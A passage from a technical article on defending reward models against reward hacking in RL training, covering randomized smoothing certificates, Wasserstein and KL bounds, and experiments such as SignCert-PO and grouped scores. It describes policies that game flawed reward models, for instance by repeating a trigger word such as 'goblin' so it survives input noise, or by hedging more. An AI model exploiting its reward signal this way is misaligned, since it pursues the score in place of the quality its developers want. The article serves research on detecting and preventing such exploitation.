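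Reusing noise for a short time is less risky. Salman and colleagues kept the same noise samples throughout each attack to stabilize it, then drew new ones for the next batch of images. Similarly, a developer could apply the same noise to all the answers in a group and redraw it at every step. The expected update would still follow g because each step uses new noise.

### When training uses the reward model's gradient

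Some methods for training image generators do pass the reward model's gradient back to the policy. Here a jagged reward really can obstruct the optimizer, and smoothing removes the obstruction. The smoothed reward has a gradient even where the original has none:

∇g(x) = E[r(x + ε) ε] / σ²

In this formula, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input x. The formula holds because g(x) is an average of r over all points z, weighted by a Gaussian density centered on x. Moving x changes only the weights, and the weight at z changes at a rate of (z − x)/σ² times its current value. Since z − x is the noise ε, the formula follows. It adds up the noise vectors, each multiplied by the score it produced, so the gradient points toward the perturbations that scored well.

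*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) uses this formula for control tasks. In a simple test, an action between −1 and 1 earned a reward of 1 if it was very close to 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This reward is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is useless. If "very close" means within 0.05 and the reward is smoothed with σ = 0.25, the smoothed reward at an action of 0 is only 0.02, but its slope is 0.17, which points toward the rewarded region.

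If that region is an error in the reward model, smoothing lowers its height from 1 to 0.16, so almost any real improvement earns a higher reward. But smoothing also lets an optimizer detect the region from much farther away, so a policy that would never have found the false peak may climb it if nothing nearby has a higher smoothed reward. AugCLIP and VQGAN-CLIP benefited from the same effect when averaging led their optimizers to recognizable pictures.

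An optimizer can estimate ∇g from samples either by averaging the reward model's gradients over noisy copies or by using the formula, which needs only scores. Levine and colleagues point out that averaging gradients can miss a cliff. If the slope is 200 on one noisy copy in 200 and zero on the others, the average slope is 1, but a sample of 100 copies has a 61 percent chance of including no steep ones. The formula can still detect the cliff because the scores on either side of it differ.

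Salman and colleagues found that attacks based on the second method were quite weak, and suspected that its variance was too high. If every noisy copy of a color image with 150,000 pixel values scores about 0.6 at σ = 0.5, each term in the average has a length of about 465, although the slope of g can't exceed 0.8. Subtracting 0.6 from every score removes most of this noise without changing the average, as a baseline does in policy-gradient training.

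### The smoothing that a policy does by itself

The formula for ∇g is also the policy-gradient formula for a policy that picks an action and adds Gaussian noise to it. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) used this connection to train such policies, and Na and Lee derive it again. A robot controller that explores with Gaussian noise therefore already optimizes a smoothed reward.

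Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that a policy's noise smooths the reward landscape according to the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads. The reward is the initial temperature, and the variance of the noise is the elapsed time. More noise blurs the peaks, and reducing the noise brings them back. On a task in which a one-legged robot has to stand, training failed both with too little noise, which left the landscape jagged, and with too much, which erased the best solution. They found similar trouble with quadrotors, whose good policies occupy a narrow spike in the landscape.

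This built-in smoothing is poor protection against reward hacking because the policy can learn to reduce it. Wang and colleagues proved that if training can adjust the noise, a Gaussian policy is never at a strict local maximum while any noise remains. A policy centered on the false interval from the earlier example earns more reward as it reduces its noise. The table shows the average overrating it receives.

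| Standard deviation of the policy's own noise | Original reward | Reward smoothed with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.80 |

The variance of the total noise is the sum of the variances from the policy's exploration and the developer's smoothing. Smoothing the reward therefore makes little difference while the policy is still exploring widely. Once the policy has become precise, only the developer's noise remains, and it keeps the overrating at or below 0.8.

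A language model's randomness comes from sampling words instead of Gaussian noise, but it can shrink in the same way. The average reward is a weighted average over answers, so without a KL penalty it is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring answer. The penalty preserves some randomness, but less where the differences in score are large. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.5, if one answer scores 5 points above another, its odds relative to that answer are multiplied by about 22,000.

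A policy can learn to write answers that withstand the noise a developer adds to the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates any fragment that contains the word "goblin", and the developer deletes 90 percent of the words at random before scoring. A single "goblin" survives in 10 percent of the noisy copies. If the policy uses the word ten times, at least one survives in 65 percent of the copies, and if it uses the word twenty times, at least one survives in 88 percent. Training on the smoothed reward would therefore favor repeating the word throughout the answer.

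## What a guarantee against a policy would have to say

With 90 percent deletion, the certificate allows twenty inserted words to change the smoothed reward by up to 0.88, so a policy that learns to write "goblin" twenty times does not violate any theorem. The certificate limits how much the score can change near a given answer, but training changes which answers the policy gives. To protect a reward model during training, a guarantee would have to limit how much an entire policy can gain from the reward model's errors. Researchers have proved theorems about adaptive attackers and about averages over whole distributions, but most of these theorems apply to something other than a reward model.

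### An attacker with no starting point

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the attacker starts from a given picture and may change it only slightly. The change does not alter what the picture shows, so if the original label was correct, a different label is an error.

A policy starts from a prompt and can write any answer, so there is no original answer to measure distance from. A developer could use the reference policy's answer to the same prompt as the original, but two answers to the same prompt usually differ by much more than any certified radius for text. The correct score also changes with the answer, and training is supposed to find answers that deserve higher scores, so a rise in the score is not in itself an error. The harm also depends on the average across prompts. A developer might tolerate a policy that exploits the reward model on one prompt in a thousand, but not one that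 does so on every prompt.

A policy also gets repeated feedback, about five million scores in a run of 10,000 steps with 512 answers each. This weakens certificates that rely on samples, since training can reinforce the answers whose estimates came out too high. An exact bound on the smoothed reward g still holds, because the proof already covers attackers who know everything about the reward model. Feedback also changes which answers the policy writes. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict preferences well on the answers in its training data and badly on those of the policy optimized against it.

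### Guarantees for agents that see corrupted observations

The closest theorems about adaptive attackers come from work on games and control tasks. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that chooses an action at every time step based on what it observes, such as a frame of a video game. An attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the observation at step t, within a budget B for the whole episode:

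√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The defense adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent acts on it. The certificate is a lower limit on the agent's expected total reward, so it can hold even if the attacker changes some of the actions.

Like a policy in training, this attacker can learn from earlier steps. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise in the first observation, and the attacker can use that information to choose the second perturbation. The attacked observations then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount, so the original smoothing proof does not apply.

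Kumar and colleagues solved this problem with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. They first showed that the attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, because at least one fixed strategy does as much harm as the random mixture. They then showed that no fixed strategy does more harm than spending the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. That attack is an ordinary shift by a distance B, so the half-space argument applies again. If the agent reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

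Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The half-space proof depends on the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome with and without the attack. Over an episode these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If the attacker uses the whole budget B, the sum has the same normal distribution, with variance B²/σ², whatever the timing of the attacks. Adapting the attack during the episode therefore doesn't change the worst case. An agent that wins 90 percent of its games without an attack wins at least 61 percent under attack when B equals the noise level σ.

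Kumar and colleagues computed certificates for Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and for one-round games of Pong, which take about 100 steps. In both, the average reward certified against every possible attack was higher than the reward that undefended agents earned under one practical attack. The certificates did not scale to full games.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) proposed a tighter certificate called ReCePS. It looks for the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes within a given divergence of the undisturbed one. Searching these infinitely many distributions is equivalent to solving a problem with only two unknown numbers. Mu and colleagues chose these numbers using 1,000 simulated episodes and ran 10,000 more to certify the result. On Cartpole and the video game Freeway, ReCePS certified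 higher returns than Policy Smoothing, although the advantage shrank as the noise increased. ReCePS can also certify an agent against an attacker who replaces a limited number of its actions.

Both methods certify agents that developers have trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents to earn a high certified return. CAMP widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, which makes it harder for a perturbation to change the agent's choice. Widening the gap directly inflated the value estimates, so the agent also learns to imitate a second network trained in the usual way. CAMP doubled the certified return in one version of Cartpole and gave smaller gains on Atari games. Training took about twice as long in most tests.

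*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), the newest work in this line, certifies a lower bound on a measure that also penalizes variation in the return. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, until too much caution lowered their returns.

In the main setting of all four papers, the attacker corrupts what the agent sees, but the reward remains correct. Wang and colleagues note that the true state still determines the reward. In reward hacking, the agent sees the prompt correctly, but the reward is wrong. The papers' certificates guarantee that an agent's return stays high, whereas defending a reward model requires a limit on how high a policy can push the score. Ono and colleagues do certify a reward model, but their radius protects only the sign of an answer's advantage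 in a single update, not the outcome of training.

A developer could try to reverse the roles in Policy Smoothing. The reference policy's answers would be the undisturbed observations, the reward model would read them, and the trained policy would be the attacker that moves each one. The proof gives an upper limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ), that holds even if the policy adapts to earlier scores. But the budget B has to cover the entire run. If the policy moves 1,000 answers by 0.1 each, B is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. At σ = 0.5, B/σ is about 6.3, so the upper limit is practically 1. A useful guarantee must therefore concern the average answer, so that it doesn't weaken with every answer the policy writes.

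### A limit on the average smoothed reward

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper bound on how much an image classifier's accuracy can fall when the pictures change by a limited amount on average, for example because of different lighting. An attacker in this setting can leave most pictures alone and concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Similarly, a policy can exploit a reward model mainly on the prompts where the reward model is weakest.

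The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance, W, between two distributions. For a given prompt, a pairing matches the reference policy's answers with the trained policy's answers so that every answer keeps its probability under its own policy. W is the smallest average distance between matched answers that any pairing can achieve. If training leaves half of the answers unchanged and moves the other half by a distance of 1, then W is at most 0.5.

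Write E_π for an average over the trained policy's answers and E_ref for one over the reference policy's answers. If r lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian, then

|E_π[g] − E_ref[g]| ≤ 2Φ(W/(2σ)) − 1

The proof uses the earlier result that the smoothed rewards of two answers a distance D apart differ by at most ψ(D) = 2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1. In the best pairing, the difference between the two averages of g equals the average difference within pairs, which is at most the average of ψ(D). Since ψ is concave, rising quickly at first and then leveling off, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of ψ(D) is at most ψ evaluated at the average distance, which is ψ(W).

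At σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.38 for W = 0.5. If half of the answers move by 1 and the rest do not move, the average of ψ(D) is 0.34, slightly below the limit. For W = 2, the limit is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing because a reward between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1.

Language model training easily exceeds that distance. If the embeddings of different words are 1 apart and the policy replaces ten words in every answer, W can be as large as 3.2, which gives a limit of 0.998. To keep the limit below 0.2, the policy could change only a quarter of its answers, by one word each.

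Measuring W is also difficult. Two answers that the same policy writes to the same prompt may differ in 50 of 100 words, which puts them about 7 apart. A developer who compared random samples from the two policies could therefore estimate W at about 7 even if training had changed nothing. A better method would be for both policies to choose their words with the same random numbers. Identical policies would then write identical answers, and the average distance between paired answers would be an upper limit on W. But once the policies choose one different word, the rest of their answers may diverge.

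For some changes, the limit does not have to grow with distance. When Kumar and colleagues certified a classifier against shifts in hue, they used noise whose distribution stays the same when every color rotates around the color wheel. A picture and its recolored version then produce the same noisy copies with the same probabilities, so the certified accuracy did not depend on the size of the shift. A reward model for text could use the same idea for features that should not affect the score. In the *reWordBench* experiments, some reward models' scores changed with the format of the final result in a math answer. If a program put every result into a randomly chosen format before scoring, a policy could gain nothing by choosing a particular one. A preference for long answers would be much harder to remove this way, because changing an answer's length usually changes its content.

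### The limit from KL divergence

Developers already measure how far a policy has moved, using KL divergence. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

|E_π[r] − E_ref[r]| ≤ √(KL/2)

The limit is 0.22 for a KL divergence of 0.1 and 0.56 for best-of-four selection. It reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 2, so it is vacuous for best-of-n selection with n = 20 or larger n.

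This bound holds for r as well as g, so it does not require smoothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more general version, in which the average reward can rise by at most √(2s²·KL). Here s measures how widely scores vary under the reference policy, and the formula requires that very high and very low scores be rare, as in a normal distribution. If smoothing reduced s from 0.3 to 0.1, the limit would fall to a third, for real improvements as well as exploits.

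The two distances respond to different changes. Suppose an image generator learns to add a faint tint that the reference policy never produces. Each picture barely changes, so W is tiny, but the KL divergence is infinite because the two policies no longer produce any of the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. But KL divergence is much easier to measure for a language model, which computes the probability of every answer it writes.

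Stopping the Wasserstein proof before its last step can give a better limit than either, namely the average of ψ(D) under the pairing that makes it smallest. Suppose training leaves 90 percent of the answers unchanged, moves 8 percent by 0.25 and replaces 2 percent with answers 7 away. At σ = 0.5, the average of ψ(D) is 0.036, compared with 0.13 from the formula based on W and 0.10 from the share of changed answers. That share is always at most √(KL/2) when the pairing keeps as many answers as possible the same.

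The optimization behind ReCePS can also tighten the KL limit if it is used to find the highest average instead of the lowest. Suppose 90 percent of the reference policy's answers have a smoothed reward of 0.3 and 10 percent have 0.8, for an average of 0.35. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference can raise the share of high-scoring answers to at most 25.7 percent, for an average of 0.43. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 0.57 because it uses only the range of the scores instead of their whole distribution.

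### The gap between score and quality

All of these bounds limit the score, but a developer wants to know how far the score exceeds the true reward. With r* for the true reward, this exploitation gap has three parts:

E_π[g − r*] = (E_π[g] − E_ref[g]) + E_ref[g − r*] + (E_ref[r*] − E_π[r*])

A guarantee against a policy would have to cover the rise in the smoothed reward during training, the reward model's average error on the reference policy's answers, and the fall in true reward during training. Smoothing certifies a limit on only the rise in the smoothed reward.

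A developer can estimate the error on reference answers by having people rate a sample of them. With 1,000 rated answers, the estimate could be off by up to about 0.12 at 99.9 percent confidence, if the ratings are right on average. The true reward of the trained policy remains unknown unless people rate its answers too.

Suppose the reference policy's answers average 0.50 in smoothed reward and 0.48 in true reward. At W = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, training can raise the average smoothed reward by at most 0.20. The table compares two policies that both raise it by 0.15.

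| Policy | Rise in smoothed reward | Error on reference answers | Fall in true reward | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes better answers | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Exploits the reward model | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The certificate is the same for both. A policy could raise the smoothed reward by 0.01 while the true reward fell from 0.48 to zero. The limit also applies to real improvements. Suppose a policy learns to correct wrong doses in its medical answers, which changes few words but raises the true reward to 0.90. At W = 0.25, its smoothed reward cannot exceed 0.70, so most of the improvement goes unrewarded.

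Limiting the fall in true reward requires an assumption about r*. If r* changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average can fall by at most L × W. Ackermann and colleagues make this assumption in a theorem about flat rewards, along with assuming a smooth reward model and a Gaussian policy whose spread stays fixed. For language, L would have to be large, since inserting "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. The assumption also makes smoothing less important, because if it holds, keeping W small limits the damage with any reward model, smoothed or not.

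Another approach bounds the whole gap at once. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the score on the reference policy's answers. Let C be the average, over the trained policy's answers, of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

|E_π[g − r*]| ≤ ε√C

For best-of-n selection, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.29 for n = 16 and 0.71 for n = 100. The gap itself can grow with n, as well as the limit on it, since *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at least about 0.17ε√n.

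The formula also gives developers a way to test smoothing before training. It holds for r as well as g, so smoothing improves the limit if g has a smaller mean squared error than r on answers that people have rated. In the earlier example with two bumps, smoothing would probably fail the test, because it flattens the correct bump more than the false one.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) proves a limit on overrating for a different use of noise. It adds noise to the scores of the n answers and selects the answer with the highest noisy score. The noise is mainly meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since the selected answers can reveal something about those preferences. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average overrating of the answer that ordinary best-of-n selects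 grows without limit as n increases. With Gumbel noise of scale b, it approaches s²/b. For s = b = 0.1, that limit is 0.1, however many answers the policy writes.

This noise protects by making selection less strict, without changing the reward model's errors. For large n, it has the same effect as a KL penalty of strength b. Unlike the smoothing certificates, this result directly bounds how much a policy overfits to the reward model's errors. However, it assumes that the errors are normally distributed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* showed that a KL penalty may give no protection when they are heavy-tailed.

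### A million certificates

So far we have assumed that the smoothed reward is computed exactly. In practice, a developer estimates it from noisy copies of the input, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1 percent, about 1,000 certificates could be wrong across a million scored answers.

Selecting high-scoring answers favors these failures when the estimate is too high. Suppose a million answers have the same true smoothed reward, but 1,000 of their estimates exceed it by more than the stated margin. Those 1,000 answers score highest, so if the developer keeps the top 1,000, every certificate in the selected group is wrong, although only 0.1 percent were wrong overall. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect more gradually, by making high-scoring answers more likely.

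The standard correction uses the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of m certificates fails is at most the sum of their individual failure rates. For a million certificates to have a total failure chance of at most 0.1 percent, each may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion. Meeting this stricter limit takes little extra computation, because the number of noisy copies needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure rate shrinks.

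| Failure rate per certificate | Noisy copies | Margin on the average score | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.059 | 2.46σ |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.102 | 2.04σ |
| 1 in a billion | 3,000 | 0.059 | 2.46σ |

Tripling the number of copies therefore restores the original margin and radius, but it adds about a million reward model runs per step to training that already needs 512,000.

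The correction remains valid when the policy chooses its answers in response to earlier scores, as long as each certificate uses fresh noise, because each new certificate still fails with a probability of at most one in a billion, whatever happened before. The developer has to set the total number of certificates in advance or divide the allowed failure rate among them by a rule that works for any number.

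If the developer reuses the same noise throughout training, the guarantee has to cover every answer the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. The number of perturbations needed grows only with the logarithm of that count, so in theory about 314,000 fixed perturbations would keep the estimates for all of them within 0.059 of their exact smoothed rewards, with 99.9 percent confidence. Scoring each answer would then take 314 times as many runs as with 1,000 fresh copies.

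Certifying the average reward avoids most of this work because it needs one certificate per policy instead of one per answer. Kumar and colleagues used a single noisy copy of each picture and certified a whole distribution with 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds. To certify 100 saved versions of a policy, a developer would need a failure rate of 0.001 percent for each. With 100,000 samples per version, the margin on the average score would be less than 0.01. However, an average can hide individual answers that the reward model greatly overrates.

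### Assumptions for a useful theorem

Sampling cannot establish a connection between the score and the true reward, so researchers have to assume one, and they have tried several kinds. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a minimum correlation between the true reward and the training reward, then trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward that meets this minimum. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model for the worst distribution of preference data within a set distance of the original. This protects the policy only if its answers stay within that distance of the original data.

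For smoothing, a useful theorem would guarantee that a rise in the smoothed reward reflects at least some real improvement. One can prove this under three assumptions. The original reward model is never wrong by more than b on any noisy copy. Adding noise to an answer changes its true reward by at most η on average. Finally, the trained policy stays within a Wasserstein distance W of the reference policy. Then

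rise in true reward ≥ rise in smoothed reward − 2b(2Φ(W/(2σ)) − 1) − 2η

The proof starts by writing the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error between −b and b. Smoothing averages both parts. The averaged true reward differs from the true reward by at most η under each policy, which accounts for the 2η term. The averaged error is a smoothed function with a range of 2b, so the Wasserstein bound, multiplied by 2b, applies to it.

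Suppose the smoothed reward rises by 0.15, with b = 0.2, η = 0.02, W = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The error can account for at most 0.08 of the rise and the noise for at most 0.04, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.03. Without smoothing or any limit on the policy, the error could account for up to 0.40, so a rise of 0.15 would not guarantee that the true reward had risen. At W = 2, smoothing hardly helps, because the error could still account for up to 0.38.

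A version based on KL divergence does not need smoothing. It replaces both deductions with 2b√(KL/2), which is 0.09 for b = 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.1. The true reward would then rise by at least 0.06, twice the smoothing theorem's guarantee in the example. Smoothing is therefore more useful when a policy makes many slight changes to its answers, which can produce a large KL divergence but a small W.

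A developer can enforce the limit on W by stopping training early, or by having people rate the latest policy's answers and using that policy as the new reference. People can check η by rating noisy copies of answers. Random deletion would fail this check, since most answers are worthless with 90 percent of their words missing. Paraphrases might pass, but they lack a certificate.

The limit b is the hardest assumption to verify. It has to hold for noisy copies of answers that the policy has not generated yet, including any that earn a large bonus for length or flattery. Smoothing cannot ensure that this limit holds, because it averages the reward model's errors.

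## What happened when language models were trained with related defenses

No theorem can establish how wrong a reward model will be on answers that no policy has written yet, so the case for smoothing depends heavily on experiments. The most direct experiment would be to average a language reward model's scores over noisy copies of each answer, train a policy on the averages and check whether its answers improve. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

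Two studies from 2026 tested the defenses closest to randomized smoothing in full reinforcement learning runs with language models. SignCert-PO applies the theory of smoothing certificates to the reward model's last layer and uses the result to weight each answer in training. Gradient regularization steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly. Neither method averages the reward over noisy inputs. The studies share three authors, so their results are not fully independent.

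### Noise inside the reward model

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested averaging over noise, but they added the noise inside the network. They ran each answer through the reward model four times, switching off a random 2 percent of its internal units each time, and took the mean score. Eisenstein and colleagues had suspected that this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, shares the weaknesses of ensembles.

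The test used prompts with several equally good answers, which a reward model should score close to one another and well above the bad answers. Viswanathan and colleagues measured both abilities and averaged the results. The dropout mean did no better than the original score for any of the four reward models, and for one of them the result fell from 69.2 to 63.3 percent. This comparison only involved scoring existing answers, not training a policy.

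Reward models often give equally good answers different scores. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore sort the answers to each prompt into groups with similar scores and give every answer in a group the same reward.

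One experiment tested grouped scores in training, using a reward model built with a known flaw. In 80 percent of the reward model's training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions correctly. In the other 20 percent, it used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the original scores hedged more and more and got worse at the task, while one trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate. The reward model's bonus for hedging is a broad error, so smoothing would probably leave it in place. Grouping can remove the incentive to hedge as long as the bonus is smaller than the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer.

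Grouping also helped with existing reward models, mostly by limiting how much accuracy policies lost in training. With one of these models, training on the original scores reduced a policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 47.2 to 39.5 percent, while training on grouped scores reduced it only to 45.9 percent.

The dropout noise may contribute little to the method's benefit. The method groups two answers if their scores are probably within a set tolerance of each other, given how much each score varies under dropout. For two of the reward models, the tolerance was 10 points and the required probability was 0.8. If two scores are 5 points apart and each has a standard deviation of 4, the probability is 0.81, so the answers share a group. If the standard deviation is 6, the probability is only 0.68, so they don't. More noise therefore makes the method less likely to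 ignore a difference. Most of the benefit could come from simple rounding, which the main comparison did not test separately.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes a general argument against dropout as a defense. Training an image generator with fresh dropout noise maximizes the average reward over that noise, and this average is itself a reward function that the generator can exploit. The paper cites previous experiments in which training collapsed even at dropout rates above 95 percent. The argument agrees with the earlier derivation for noisy scores, but it does not establish that the averaged reward has as many exploitable errors as the original.

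The paraphrase experiments of Wu and colleagues come closer to smoothing over text, because they made the reward model less sensitive to the wording of its input by penalizing it for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original. As a control, they trained another reward model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra data, without the penalty. On chat prompts, the extra data prevented less than half as much accuracy loss from altered text as the penalty did. They tested policies only with best-of-64 selection and fine-tuning on the selected answers. Best-of-64 selection has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the reference policy, whereas the reinforcement learning runs in the SignCert-PO study reached about 100 before the gold score began to fall.

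### Discounting answers whose advantage could easily flip

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often happens because training makes a bad answer more likely when it should make it less likely. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage A is positive. A is the answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers sampled for the same prompt.

SignCert-PO measures how easily A would change sign if the reward model had learned slightly different parameters. The last layer of a reward model takes a list of features h, which has 2,048 entries in the smallest model they used, and computes the score as a weighted sum with weights w. The advantage is therefore w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of h over the group. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the shortest change that can flip the sign has length

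Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Training then multiplies each answer's advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

Suppose A is 0.4 and h is at distance 2 from the group average. Then Δ is 0.2, and with ε = 0.1 the weight is 0.5, so the answer counts as if its advantage were 0.2. If the distance were 5, Δ would be 0.08 and the weight −0.25. Training would then make the answer less likely, even though it scored above average. SignCert-PO chooses ε for each batch so that a fixed share of the answers gets negative weights. In the best setting for the smallest model, this share was 40 percent.

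The length Δ also equals the radius that Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives for this decision. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 on the weights w, the advantage in the example keeps its sign with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, so the certified radius is 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 0.2. This matches Δ exactly because the boundary where the sign changes is flat in the space of weights. The formula makes sampling unnecessary, and a training step took about 7.5 seconds with or without the method.

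SignCert-PO does not average over this noise, and doing so would have no effect. The score is a weighted sum, so zero-mean noise in either w or h averages out and leaves the original advantage. For smoothing to change the scores of such a reward model, a developer has to add the noise earlier in the network, for example to the word embeddings.

Like the certificates for scores, this one guarantees stability but not correctness. If the reward model overrates an answer because it contains a list, that answer can have a large advantage and a large radius, and training will then reinforce it at nearly full strength.

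Ono and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts, and on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They used the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. Ordinary training here means Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

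| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Best other defense | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% (AdvPO) | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% (BSPO) | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% (AdvPO) | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% (AdvPO) | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% (UWO) | 48.6% |
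| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% (AdvPO) | 50.8% |

AdvPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and BSPO limits the policy to answers that an earlier policy could plausibly have produced. UWO uses an ensemble of three reward models and penalizes disagreement among them. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the policy trained with the ensemble ended at 6.1 percent, well below the starting policy.

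SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, it scored 12 points below BSPO and did no better than ordinary training. Its large gain with Pythia 1B depends on when training stops. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8 percent and then collapsed to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.0. SignCert-PO therefore finished 39 points above ordinary training's final win rate, but only about 4 points above ordinary training's peak. A developer without a gold model would not know when to stop ordinary training to get that peak.

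The choice of settings poses a similar problem, because Ono and colleagues chose them for every method by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. A developer could not do this without access to the true reward. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO scored 20 percent when it reversed a tenth of the answers, 60 percent when it reversed four tenths and 53 percent when it reversed half. With Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, reversing a tenth worked best. Carrying over the best setting from one model to the other would have lost much of the benefit.

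SignCert-PO also did not remove the need for a KL penalty. With a very small penalty, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. When the researchers trained the reward model for so long that it overfitted, ordinary training reached 64 percent and SignCert-PO reached at most 56 percent.

Some checks support the main result. One used Gemma 3, a language model unrelated to the policies and reward models, as the judge of the Pythia 1B summaries. Win rates were lower, but SignCert-PO's summaries still beat the reference 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers during the run raised the win rate to 57.6 percent for ordinary training and 62.3 percent for SignCert-PO.

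Ono and colleagues also tried replacing Δ with a radius that depends only on the size of the advantage and ignores the features. This version reached 54.3 percent, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from discounting or reversing answers that scored close to their group's average. Viswanathan and colleagues' grouping method also works by disregarding small differences in score. Input smoothing, by contrast, shrinks large, deserved differences between similar answers as well.

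The result most relevant to smoothing comes from a test that involved no training. For 500 prompts, Ono and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the reward model's word embeddings and recorded how often each answer's advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a correlation of 0.67 with Δ, so the answers that SignCert-PO discounts are largely ones whose advantages would also be unstable under input noise. This suggests that a developer could use a few noisy copies of each answer to identify unreliable scores, then discount those answers instead of averaging the copies' scores. It remains unknown whether a policy trained on the average would improve.

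### Steering training toward flat regions

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and penalizes steepness in the policy's parameters. If J is the policy's average reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to those parameters, training maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method computes the gradient at the current parameters and again after a tiny step that lowers the reward. The difference between the two gradients indicates which way to move to make the reward flatter. Kim and Sim's weight perturbation for image generators is closely related.

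Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that flatness makes a reward model more accurate on the answers a policy writes. The penalty leads training to flat peaks, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the average reward. At such a peak, small changes to the answers also barely change the reward, so the policy rarely writes two similar answers with very different scores. If similar answers have similar true quality, at least one score in such a pair must be wrong, so avoiding these pairs removes a source of error.

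The last step has an exact form. Let P be the probability that two answers from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K. Let L be the most that true quality can change per unit of distance. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

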